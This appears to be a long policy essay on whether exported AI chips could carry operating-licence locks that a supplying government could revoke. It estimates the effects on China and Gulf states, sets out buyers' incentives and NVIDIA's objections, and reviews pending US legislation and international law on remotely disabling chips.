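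The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If all these chips had locks, the authority could halve China's computing power by withholding licences.

But that would only bring China back to the 3 million H100e it had before the sale. In the meantime it would have had twice as much, and it would keep every model it had trained. The loss in the formula is therefore mostly the end of a temporary gain, unless the imports displaced something, such as Huawei chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have ordered. Only in that case could the authority leave China worse off than if it had never sold the chips.

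### Rented chips can already be cut off

Rented chips are the exception to *r* = 0, because the cloud provider can close the account. By ChinaTalk's figures, they make up 36% of the computing power China can use, or between 25% and 50% depending on where rentals fall in their estimated range. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half.

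*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* narrows the rental figure only to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. A reader replied that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right that the delay matters less, at least for a run that stays inside one foreign data centre, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another.

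The United States has begun to restrict this supply. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that suppliers and investors are already pulling back from business related to China.

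If the United States issued the operating licences, rented chips would be a poor substitute for revoked ones. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so the US government could also forbid most rentals. A state could still rent through front companies or spread its work over many small accounts, but these methods would suit small jobs, such as answering users' questions, better than a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place.

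Chinese companies also could not easily replace the lost chips by spending more. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading AI developers, already have more money than they can spend on the computing power available to them, according to Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*.

### A Gulf state without a chip industry

In July 2026 the United States approved large purchases of advanced chips by the United Arab Emirates, which had helped it in a military campaign in the Middle East (Avdeev 2026, *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Suppose a state in this position held 500,000 H100e, all imported and needing licences, and then broke with the authority.

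If the state couldn't unlock any chips, it would have none left to double, so the recovery formula wouldn't apply. It would have to find another supplier, most obviously China. Even if Huawei sold the state a tenth of its 2026 output every year, or 88,000 H100e, replacing the lost chips would take almost six years. China would also be short of chips and might not want to sell that many.

Unlocking revoked chips matters far more to a state without a chip industry than to China. Unlocking a fifth of its chips would give such a state the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, more than Huawei's whole data centre in Inner Mongolia. It probably has fewer engineers who could unlock them than China does, though a friendly government with such engineers might help.

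If the state had bought half its chips before locks existed, it would keep 250,000 H100e in any case.

### From computing power to capability

A state that loses half its computing power keeps the models it has already trained, so it does not lose half its AI capability. How much it loses depends on what it can still do with those models and what it can no longer build.

OpenAI's use of chips gives a rough idea of what a developer would have to cut. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. If a Chinese developer split 100 units of computing the same way and lost 25, it could maintain full service by cutting research from 50 units to 25. If it lost 50, full service would leave nothing for research. It could instead protect its research and turn users away.

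A government can decide who gets the country's remaining AI computing power. China's armed forces don't publish how much they use, but if they used 5% of the original total, a 50% loss would still leave the country with ten times what they needed. Revocation would therefore be a very weak way to stop an army from using models it already has. Civilian users would probably be affected first, followed by companies trying to train the next generation of models.

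#### Running models and training them

Running a large model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China under the 2023 export rules, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. If chips like these had locks, revoking them would disrupt AI services far more than their H100e count suggests.

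Training is harder to move to Chinese chips because their software is less reliable. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but says they could train on domestic chips at a higher cost. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA.

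That evidence may already be out of date. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's account is right, domestic chips can already support very large training runs, though the account doesn't show what the run cost or how many attempts it took.

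Poor software for domestic chips would make the loss larger. Suppose China's domestic and imported chips have equal total rated computing power, but the domestic chips do only 70% as much useful work. Losing all the imports would then cut China's useful computing power by 59% instead of 50%. With a doubling time of 24 months, recovery would take about 31 months instead of 24. Better software would shorten the recovery, and a shortage of foreign chips would give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve it.

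#### Open weights and better algorithms

A state that can't train a leading model may be able to download one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can copy these open-weight models and run them on their own chips. This would help a Gulf state most. With a few thousand working chips, it could offer its ministries a model close to the best in the world, but it couldn't serve millions of people at once.

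China has less to gain from other countries' open models because its own companies publish the best ones. If revocation slowed those companies, it would also set back everyone who relies on their models, including the Gulf state. China could then fall back on American open-weight models as long as American companies kept publishing them.

Better algorithms would also help by reducing the computing power needed for a given result. If they halved that requirement every year, a state that had lost half its chips could do as much after a year as it could before the loss, even with no new chips. It would recover sooner if its domestic supply were also growing. But its rivals could use most of the same algorithms on their larger stocks of chips, so the state would not regain its old position relative to them.

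### What the current gap with American models shows

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind.

Three months is a short gap for a country with about a seventh as many chips as have gone to the United States. It suggests that a state can stay close to the leaders with much less computing power, at least in the abilities that benchmarks measure. A loss of 25% or even 50% might add less to the gap than the recovery times in the table imply, because Chinese companies would keep improving their models with the chips they had left.

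But Chinese developers got that close using imported and rented chips, so the gap doesn't show how they would do without those chips. The comparison also leaves out any stronger models that American companies haven't released, and benchmark scores don't measure how many people a country can serve. The gap is also wider in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters a great deal to a state in conflict with the authority.

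### What a delay of months is worth

A supporter of revocation could accept all these recovery times and still argue that even a year's delay matters, because AI computing power grows so quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total grows about 3.3-fold a year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the growth of the total will probably slow towards that rate. If China needed 24 months to return to its old level, the rest of the world would by then have between 6 and 11 times as much computing power as at the start, and China's share of the total would be much smaller.

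A temporary lead could have lasting value, for example in cybersecurity. If the authority's models can find software flaws that the other state's models can't yet find, the authority's companies have time to fix them. If they use that time, each extra month of delay lets them fix more, and the repairs remain after the other state catches up.

The value of the delay also depends on when it starts. A state that plans to break with the authority can wait until it has finished training an important model, then run that model on its remaining chips. It might not need a newer model during a short war. The authority is more likely to set the state back if it acts first, partway through a training run, though a state with a reserve of licences might still finish the run.

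Rapid growth also makes the lost chips less important over time. China's imports of 1.8 million H100e are about 9% of a world total of 20 million, but would be only around 1% after two years of growth at these rates. By then China's position would depend much more on how many chips it could make or buy each year than on the ones it had lost.

A delay of several months could greatly hinder a state racing to develop new AI capabilities but barely affect one that only wants to use those it already has.

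### Measurements that would narrow the range

If every import had a lock, the recovery time for China would still be uncertain for several reasons. The table varies one quantity at a time, starting from an imported share of 50%, a doubling time of 24 months and no unlocking:

| Quantity | Plausible range | Recovery time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imported share at the end of 2026 | 30% to 55% | 12 to 28 months |
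| Doubling time from other supplies | 16 to 43 months | 16 to 43 months |
| Share of locked chips that China unlocks | 0% to 100% | 24 months to none |

The imported share depends mostly on smuggling. Epoch AI's range is wide because nobody knows whether investigators catch 10% of the trade or 80%. Chips that report their location would help narrow it, as would audits comparing what cloud companies bought with what is in their data centres. Bloomberg made such a comparison for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and found that it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA's inspections accounted for only about 86,000.

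To estimate the doubling time, analysts most need to know how much working HBM Chinese factories produce and how much foreign HBM still reaches China. Taking apart new Huawei chips would help answer both questions, since the memory inside can often be traced to its maker. Independent tests of Huawei's systems on real training runs would show how much of their rated performance developers get.

ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The estimate of that share is the most uncertain in this account. A rule requiring providers to identify and report these customers would replace it with a count.

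The new restrictions on remote access may provide the best evidence. If Chinese companies lose much of the computing power they rent, outsiders will be able to see whether they release new models more slowly, raise prices or limit the number of users. Losing rented chips would resemble a revocation of chips that could not be unlocked. To interpret the results, researchers would need to find out, before the contracts end, how much computing power each company rents.

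## Would a state buy chips that a rival can revoke?

Imported chips provide about half of the AI computing power inside China, and none of them needs a licence to operate. An authority that wanted the power to revoke chips there would first have to sell China some with locks. Sceptics expect the states most worth constraining to refuse to buy them. Nobody has tested this, because no company sells an AI chip with such a lock, but China's government has already had to decide how to treat chips it said might contain one.

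### The H20 affair

The United States stopped sales of the H20, the chip NVIDIA had designed for China, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies for NVIDIA's products.

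In May, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, described his plans for a bill in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He wanted regulators to require a way to check where exported chips were and a way to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. The second requirement would have been a form of operating licence, and Foster admitted that it would be harder to build than location checks.

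NVIDIA rejected the suspicions in August in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Buyers can't easily confirm the denial, since a hidden circuit could be very small. Chinese authorities still went on to discourage companies from buying H20s.

China's treatment of the more powerful H200 was less consistent. In January 2026 Beijing allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy it, according to the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters. In early March Beijing had still not approved the import of about 250,000 finished H200s. By December NVIDIA had stopped selling H200s to China under licence, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

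#### Security fears or industrial policy?

Beijing was more willing, at least for a time, to admit the H200 than the H20, which it had less use for. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic, so Chinese chips can replace it more easily. Reuters' sources described the January approval as a balance between China's need for AI chips and its wish to encourage domestic ones. If fear of a hidden switch had decided these purchases, Beijing should have treated the two chips much the same, because one American company designed both and the US government could have ordered it to tamper with either.

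Industrial policy therefore probably explains more of China's buying decisions than security concerns do. A public security warning also lets the government steer companies towards Huawei without admitting to protectionism.

The fear may still be sincere. A government can keep a suspect chip out of its ministries and weapons laboratories while letting a shopping website use it. Security and protectionism also overlap as motives, because one reason to build a domestic chip industry is the fear that a foreign supplier will cut off sales. The clearest test of motive will come if Chinese chips match American ones and Beijing no longer needs to protect its manufacturers. Restrictions that continued after that would suggest a concern about security.

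The manufacturer in that affair denied that its chips had an off switch. Buyers would presumably be more reluctant to accept an operating licence, because the manufacturer would openly advertise that it could switch the chips off.

### What NVIDIA objects to

In its post, NVIDIA denies that its chips have kill switches and argues that no chip should have one. Its main example is the Clipper chip, a device the US government introduced in 1993 that encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys to read them. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and the government's access made people trust it less. NVIDIA expects a kill switch to have the same problems and to give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack.

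The comparison with Clipper holds for the signing key, since anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures. But unlike a Clipper key, which exposed private messages, an operating licence gives the authority no access to the data on a chip. The worst result for an honest owner would be a stopped chip, which would be serious in a hospital or an air-traffic system. NVIDIA lists both among its customers.

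NVIDIA also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This is the better argument from a buyer's point of view, because it would apply even if the switch had no flaws and the seller had disclosed it. The post accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone because they are optional software that the user controls. A noncooperative state would turn such a feature off. An operating licence therefore has to be outside the user's control, which is what NVIDIA finds unacceptable in a kill switch.

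The company had a commercial reason to take this position. China provided $17 billion of its revenue, or 13%, in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

### From start-up locks to location checks

Ten days after Foster described his plans, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill covered only the first of his aims. It would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the unofficial bill tracker wtfvote.us.

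The revision loosened the requirements for chipmakers and their customers. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman notes that the committee's version moved the deadline for the first security mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to a year. It also made on-site audits one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose from, and audits described only as "periodic" might give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrived.

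The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, still objected in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Foster recalled NVIDIA's representatives reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this in its summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

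They put nothing in writing, NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill. The account is still believable, because NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool can already show which country a chip is in. It is also compatible with a weaker form of the association's complaint, that a company may be able to report the location of its honest customers' chips without knowing whether the method would defeat a determined smuggler.

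In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill and two others to the annual defence act (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the location requirement will probably become law.

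One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until mid-2028 or later. Access to chips China can't otherwise buy is the best inducement the United States could offer it to accept locks, and this bill would prevent that offer.

#### Does the wording forbid a kill switch?

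Supporters of the Chip Security Act often answer NVIDIA by saying the bill rules out kill switches. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. FDD Action (2026), which urged a yes vote in March, reads the committee's version as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version of it for the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch". The bill therefore does not oblige the commerce secretary to require one, but the clause does not stop the secretary from requiring one under another law or a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily. An earlier draft from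 August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), had a very similar disclaimer.

The June version might even let the secretary require operating licences later. Within two years of enactment, the secretary must assess possible improvements to the first mechanisms, including methods for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and an operating licence is such a method. The secretary may then require the improvements within another two years, which would be late 2030 if the bill passed this December. A chipmaker could argue in court that the disclaimer shows Congress never intended this, and it might well win. But a foreign government would still have some reason to buy its chips before 2030, because the new requirements would apply only to chips exported or transferred after they took effect.

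Foster wants to go further, and Newsroom America reports that he will introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip could connect only after its licence is verified. If the check happens only when a chip joins an outside network, a state could avoid it by isolating the chip. If the chip can't work at all without passing the check, the bill would create the first legal requirement for the kind of lock that could constrain a noncooperative state.

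### What supporters offer buyers

CAIS Action Fund's reply to NVIDIA is about location checks. It favours a method in which a trusted server times a signal's trip to the chip and back, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles. The owner would control the software, its presence would be public, and it could not slow the chip or see its work. The group says that it and NVIDIA both oppose kill switches.

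This is a good answer on tracking, but anyone who gives it concedes the argument about revocation. The supporters closest to getting a law passed have won votes partly by promising that the chips will keep running.

Advocates of operating licences could publish the lock's design, as the flexHEG proposals would, and let the buyer inspect samples. This would reassure the buyer that the chip contained no second, hidden switch, but the disclosed switch would still let a foreign government stop the chip.

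The other offer is better access to chips. CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks the United States must either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling, and that restrictions push countries towards Chinese technology. The August 2025 draft accordingly raised the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" for partners whose chips had security mechanisms. Under the June 2026 version, the secretary would only report any recommendations for relaxing export controls in return, which is too uncertain for a buyer to plan a data centre around.

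Buyers also have some bargaining power under the June version. The secretary may waive the requirements after finding, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness and that foreign chips not subject to them are available in sufficient volume. The more chips Huawei can export, the easier it is for an American chipmaker to ask for the waiver, even for customers who would never buy from Huawei.

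### When accepting a lock makes sense

A state deciding whether to buy locked chips has to compare them with the best unlocked chips it can get for the same money. Suppose that a locked chip is worth 100 to the buyer over its working life if nobody revokes it, and that the best unlocked alternative is worth *A*. If the authority revokes the chip, the buyer loses *C*, which includes the rest of the chip's useful life and the disruption of losing it suddenly. If *q* is the chance of revocation, the buyer does better with the locked chip when

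100 − *q* × *C* > *A*

The highest chance of revocation it should accept is therefore (100 − *A*)/*C*. The values below are invented, but they reflect how easily each buyer could manage without American chips:

| Buyer and choice | Value of the alternative (*A*) | Loss if revoked (*C*) | Highest acceptable chance of revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, choosing between locked American chips and its own | 60 | 80 | 50% |
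| The Emirates, if all American chips have locks | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| The European Union, if all American chips have locks | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Any of them, if the same chip is on sale without a lock | 100 | 80 or 100 | 0% |

The last row describes today's market. Even a close ally that puts the chance of revocation at 1% has no reason to choose a locked chip when the unlocked version is the same price. The authority would have to withdraw the unlocked version everywhere or compensate buyers. An ally with a 1% chance of losing 100 would need a benefit worth only 1, such as 1% more chips for the same money. A rival that expected a 50% chance of losing 80 would want compensation worth 40.

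#### China

China is the hardest of the three to persuade, because it can make its own chips and has more reason to expect a cut-off. At a 50% chance of revocation, the two choices in the table are equally good. If Huawei's chips improved until they were worth 80, China should accept at most a 25% chance of revocation.

China could also buy both kinds of chip and split the work between them, running shopping sites and chatbots on locked American chips and keeping Huawei's for the armed forces. Revocation would then disrupt much of the civilian economy but barely affect the military work that the authority probably cared about most. Beijing's decision to let three large companies buy H200s is consistent with such a split, though it doesn't show that anyone planned one.

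Some states that plan to defy the authority would still buy locked chips. Suppose a locked chip is worth 100, spread evenly over three years, and a domestic chip is worth 60. A state that plans to break with the authority after two years would get 67 from the locked chip before the cut-off, and could prepare for the disruption, so it should buy. A state that plans to break after one year would get only 33 and should decline.

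This weakens the sceptics' claim that locks will drive hostile buyers away. But a state that buys on these terms has already accepted the loss of its chips, so the authority's threat to revoke them is unlikely to change the state's plans.

#### The Emirates

The Emirates have no chip industry of their own and little chance of getting enough chips from China. They also have an American promise of supply, described as "ironclad". They would probably accept locks on their chips if the alternative were having none.

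A lock, however, would let the supplying government disable chips the Emirates already had by withholding operating licences, whereas breaking a promise to sell new chips would only cut off future supply. The Emirates could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a reserve of several months' licences or a guaranteed place in the queue for each new generation of chips. A longer reserve would make the lock easier to accept, but it would also give the Emirates more time to find other chips if relations broke down.

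#### The European Union

Revocable chips would face political resistance even in European countries, which are allies of the United States and can't make leading AI chips in large numbers. The European Union's 2026 package on technological sovereignty seeks to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch", and an operating licence signed in Washington would give the United States one. The American order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June, and the limits on Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October, must have strengthened this concern.

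Europe might accept chips whose licences it could sign itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement in which a signature from any one of several governments is enough. The United States would then lose the power Europe objects to, because it could not revoke a European data centre's chips alone. The lock would still help against theft and smuggling, since chips taken elsewhere would need a signature from one of these governments. The United States may find this acceptable, as it has far less reason to revoke a German data centre's chips than to stop them from reaching China.

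### What sales of locked chips would show

NVIDIA's new rule that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence may provide the first evidence on whether buyers accept monitoring, a milder condition than a lock. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA announced the rule alongside its plans for following the new American rules on remote access, which affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. If the cloud companies keep buying, that will show they tolerate monitoring when they have few other suppliers. It won't show that they would tolerate a lock, because a chip that stops reporting to Fleet Intelligence still runs.

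Sales of chips with operating licences would be more informative if the seller offered the same chip with and without the lock, at different prices. If buyers in some country would take the locked version only at a 10% discount, and losing a chip would cost them about its full price, they would appear to expect roughly a 10% chance of revocation. A smaller discount could mean that they trusted the authority or that their engineers expected to break the lock. To tell which, the authority would need to know what the buyers did with the chips, particularly whether they sent any to a laboratory.

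If every good chip had a lock, sales would show only that buyers needed chips. The authority would learn more from how a state used them. A government that ran its tax office, power grid and military planning on locked chips would lose a great deal if the authority revoked them. If it used them only for work it could interrupt without much harm, sales figures would overstate the authority's leverage.

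## Is remote disabling coercion or a use of force under international law?

A government that ran its hospitals and power grid on revocable chips would probably call the loss of those chips an attack. Whether that was legally correct would depend on how the loss affected people and on whether the authority had actively disabled the chips or only stopped providing a service they needed.

### Force, armed attack and coercion

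Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" between states. According to *Use of force*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so economic pressure normally falls outside it. States may still use force in self-defence, with the UN Security Council's authorisation, or with the consent of the state where they use it.

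Article 51 allows self-defence against an armed attack, which is more serious than other uses of force. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, made this distinction in 1986 in a case that Nicaragua brought over American support for the contra rebels and the mining of its ports. The court used an operation's "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from a mere border incident. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force that is too small to justify using force in self-defence.

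The same judgment sets out the rule against intervention. A state may not coerce another over matters each state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Nicaragua argued that the United States had broken this rule by ending aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, banning all trade. The court disagreed. Its ruling is the best precedent for an authority that wants to withhold operating licences, though the court dealt with the point in one sentence and gave no reasons.

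*Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing* (Székely 2024) defends a wider reading of the law. A 1970 UN declaration says no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights, and during the oil embargo of 1973–74 the United States itself read such declarations as banning economic coercion. But the declaration isn't binding, and Székely concludes that the legal status of export controls remains unclear. States have imposed so many sanctions since the embargo that the narrower reading probably describes the law better.

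### When a machine stops but nothing breaks

A chip whose licence lapses suffers no damage. Governments broadly agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it causes physical damage, injury or death, but they disagree about operations that only stop a system from working.

The best-known attempt to work out the rules is the Tallinn Manual, written by a group of legal experts. Its 2017 edition has 154 rules, none of them binding, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. The experts apply the test of scale and effects, and weigh factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the operation is military. Published national positions, which CCDCOE has collected, suggest different answers for halted chips:

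| Country | Position on operations without physical damage | Likely view of halted chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel (2020) | Force involves expected physical damage, injury or death, though future practice may justify another look | Not force, unless the halt makes something crash or break |
| Finland (2020) | The effects must resemble those of force. Whether an economic collapse could count as an armed attack needs more thought | Probably not force, except perhaps in an economic collapse |
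| Italy (2021) | Controversial, but there is a case for including interruptions of essential services | Possibly force, if essential services stop |
| France (2019) | Possible, depending on who is behind the operation, how far it intrudes and what it targets | Possibly force, especially if a foreign military disables defence systems |
| Ireland (2023) | Possible if it significantly impairs critical infrastructure | Possibly force, if the power grid or hospitals depend on the chips |

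As of 2022, according to CCDCOE, no state had claimed that a non-destructive operation against its critical infrastructure was a use of force.

UN negotiations have not settled the matter. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, describe a split between governments that consider existing law sufficient and others, including Russia and China, that want new binding rules. The National (2026) reports that negotiators dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force before adopting their final report in July 2025. Global Partners Digital (2025) found that successive drafts also lost language on international law that governments had accepted in earlier years.

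A separate dispute is over what counts as an "attack" under the laws of war, which apply only once an armed conflict exists. An attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) found 24 states that had mentioned what counts as an attack in cyberspace. Six required physical harm or something equivalent, twelve took a wider view that can include loss of function, and six left the question open. Slovenia and Colombia, which both published positions in 2025, are among those taking the wider view.

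On the narrower reading, loss of function counts only if someone has to replace physical parts, so the design of the lock could matter legally. A chip whose licence has lapsed works again once it receives a new licence, but a sealed flexHEG device that burns out its chip's fuses destroys the chip.

An operation too mild to count as force may still violate the target's sovereignty, but governments have not agreed on when this happens, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports Thailand's 2025 position that operations below the threshold of force are still wrongful. New Zealand said that year that not every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty. The American view is closer to New Zealand's. In a 2016 speech cited in Visek's *International Law and Cyberspace* (2024), the State Department's legal adviser said that remote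 operations on devices in another country are not automatically unlawful, particularly if their effects are minimal.

### Sending a command or withholding a licence

An authority that sends a disabling command interferes with equipment on another state's territory, and lawyers would treat this as a cyber operation and examine its effects. Letting a licence expire involves no command and is an omission. A state is responsible for an omission only if it had a duty to act, and general international law imposes no duty to keep a foreign buyer's chips running.

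The Nicaragua judgment supports this distinction. The court held that a state need not continue trading longer than it wants unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it. It also said Nicaragua must have known that American aid depended on the president's view of its conduct. A buyer who knows that a chip's permission lasts a week is in a similar position.

But the American embargo on Nicaragua stopped only new trade, and Nicaragua could go on using any American tractor it already owned. A state whose chip licences lapse loses the use of equipment it has paid for. The licensing authority may also have created the dependence it later exploits, by requiring chipmakers to build chips that stop working without its signature. A lawyer for the buyer could therefore treat the design, the sale and the refusal to renew the licences as a single act. Similarly, few people would say that an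 engineer who fits a timer to a dam's floodgates and then declines to reset it has done nothing to the dam.

The comparison is weaker if the dam's owner knew about the timer and bought the gates anyway. The distinction between sending a disabling command and letting a licence lapse therefore probably holds when the seller has disclosed the licence and the harm is mostly economic. The distinction gets weaker as the harm grows, because governments judge force mainly by its effects. However, governments assume in their published positions that a state has carried out some operation, and no court has decided whether withholding a signature counts as an operation.

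Some ways of revoking a chip are hard to classify as either acting on it or withholding something from it. If the authority sends a firmware update that cancels a chip's remaining allowance, it has acted, even if the update looks like routine maintenance. Telling counterparties to distrust a chip's credentials is easier to defend, because it changes nothing on the chip and leaves outsiders to decide whom they deal with. The Starlink and Anthropic cut-offs of 2026 are weak precedents for chips, because the providers withheld services they ran themselves.

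### Consent, disclosure and the chipmaker

Consent can make an otherwise unlawful intrusion lawful, but it has to come from the state. A cloud company that accepts a chipmaker's terms of sale does not consent on the state's behalf. An authority that wanted a secure legal basis would need an agreement between governments on who may disable the chips, for what reasons and with how much notice. An agreement that allowed disabling only in cases of smuggling would not cover a tariff dispute.

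The buyer's government could also withdraw its consent to future commands, and the authority would then need another justification for sending one. Withdrawing consent would matter less if the authority instead declined to renew a licence, because its main defence would be that it never had a duty to renew.

A promise of continued supply could create such a duty, but only if it is legally binding. In the Nicaragua case, the court found that the new Nicaraguan government's pledge to hold free elections was political and created no legal obligation. An American assurance to the Emirates that their chips would keep running might also not be binding unless the two governments put it in a treaty or another legally binding instrument.

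The rules on force and intervention bind states, so a government would not be responsible if a chipmaker stopped issuing licences for its own commercial reasons, though the chipmaker might face a claim for breach of contract. If an official orders the chipmaker to stop, the government is responsible for the order. Responsibility is harder to determine in cases between these two. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice refused to attribute the contras' acts in general to the United States, even though it had funded, trained and armed them, because the evidence did not establish enough control.

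A chipmaker that needs its government's approval for exports may do what it thinks the government wants, but that would not prove the government had directed it. The conflicting accounts of who limited Starshield in October show how hard such proof could be to find. This problem of proof largely disappears if the government holds the signing key itself.

### Countermeasures and the security exception

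An unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty needs no excuse. If withholding licences does break a duty, the authority can still try to justify it as a countermeasure, meaning a temporary breach in response to another state's breach. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main conditions:

- The target must have broken an international obligation, and the aim must be to make it comply.
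- The measure must be proportionate to the injury.
- The injured state must ask the target to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measure should be reversible as far as possible.
- It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Operating licences help meet several of these conditions, because the authority can stop particular chips and restart them later. If a state had diverted 500 of its 100,000 chips in breach of a treaty, withholding licences for a similar number would be much easier to justify than stopping all 100,000. A ten-day reserve would also leave time for talks. The state itself must still have broken an international obligation, so a private company's breach of its sales contract would not be enough.

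Normally, only the injured state may take countermeasures. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that any wrong Nicaragua had done to El Salvador could justify proportionate countermeasures by El Salvador but not by the United States. An American authority that withheld licences because a state had wronged its neighbour would face the same objection. The International Law Commission left open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, and governments still disagree.

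Trade treaties can impose duties that general international law does not. The United States had a friendship treaty with Nicaragua that either side could end only with a year's notice, but in 1985 it imposed an embargo on the same day it gave notice. The International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to three that the embargo had broken the treaty. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" for essential security, so the court could judge whether the embargo was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a new threat that year, since the United States had been criticising them for four years.

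World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give governments more freedom to act. Article XXI of the main agreement on trade in goods allows a member to take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In a dispute over Russian transit restrictions, a WTO panel held that members are not the sole judges of whether the exception applies, though it left them wide discretion. No panel has applied these rules to export controls on AI chips, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026).

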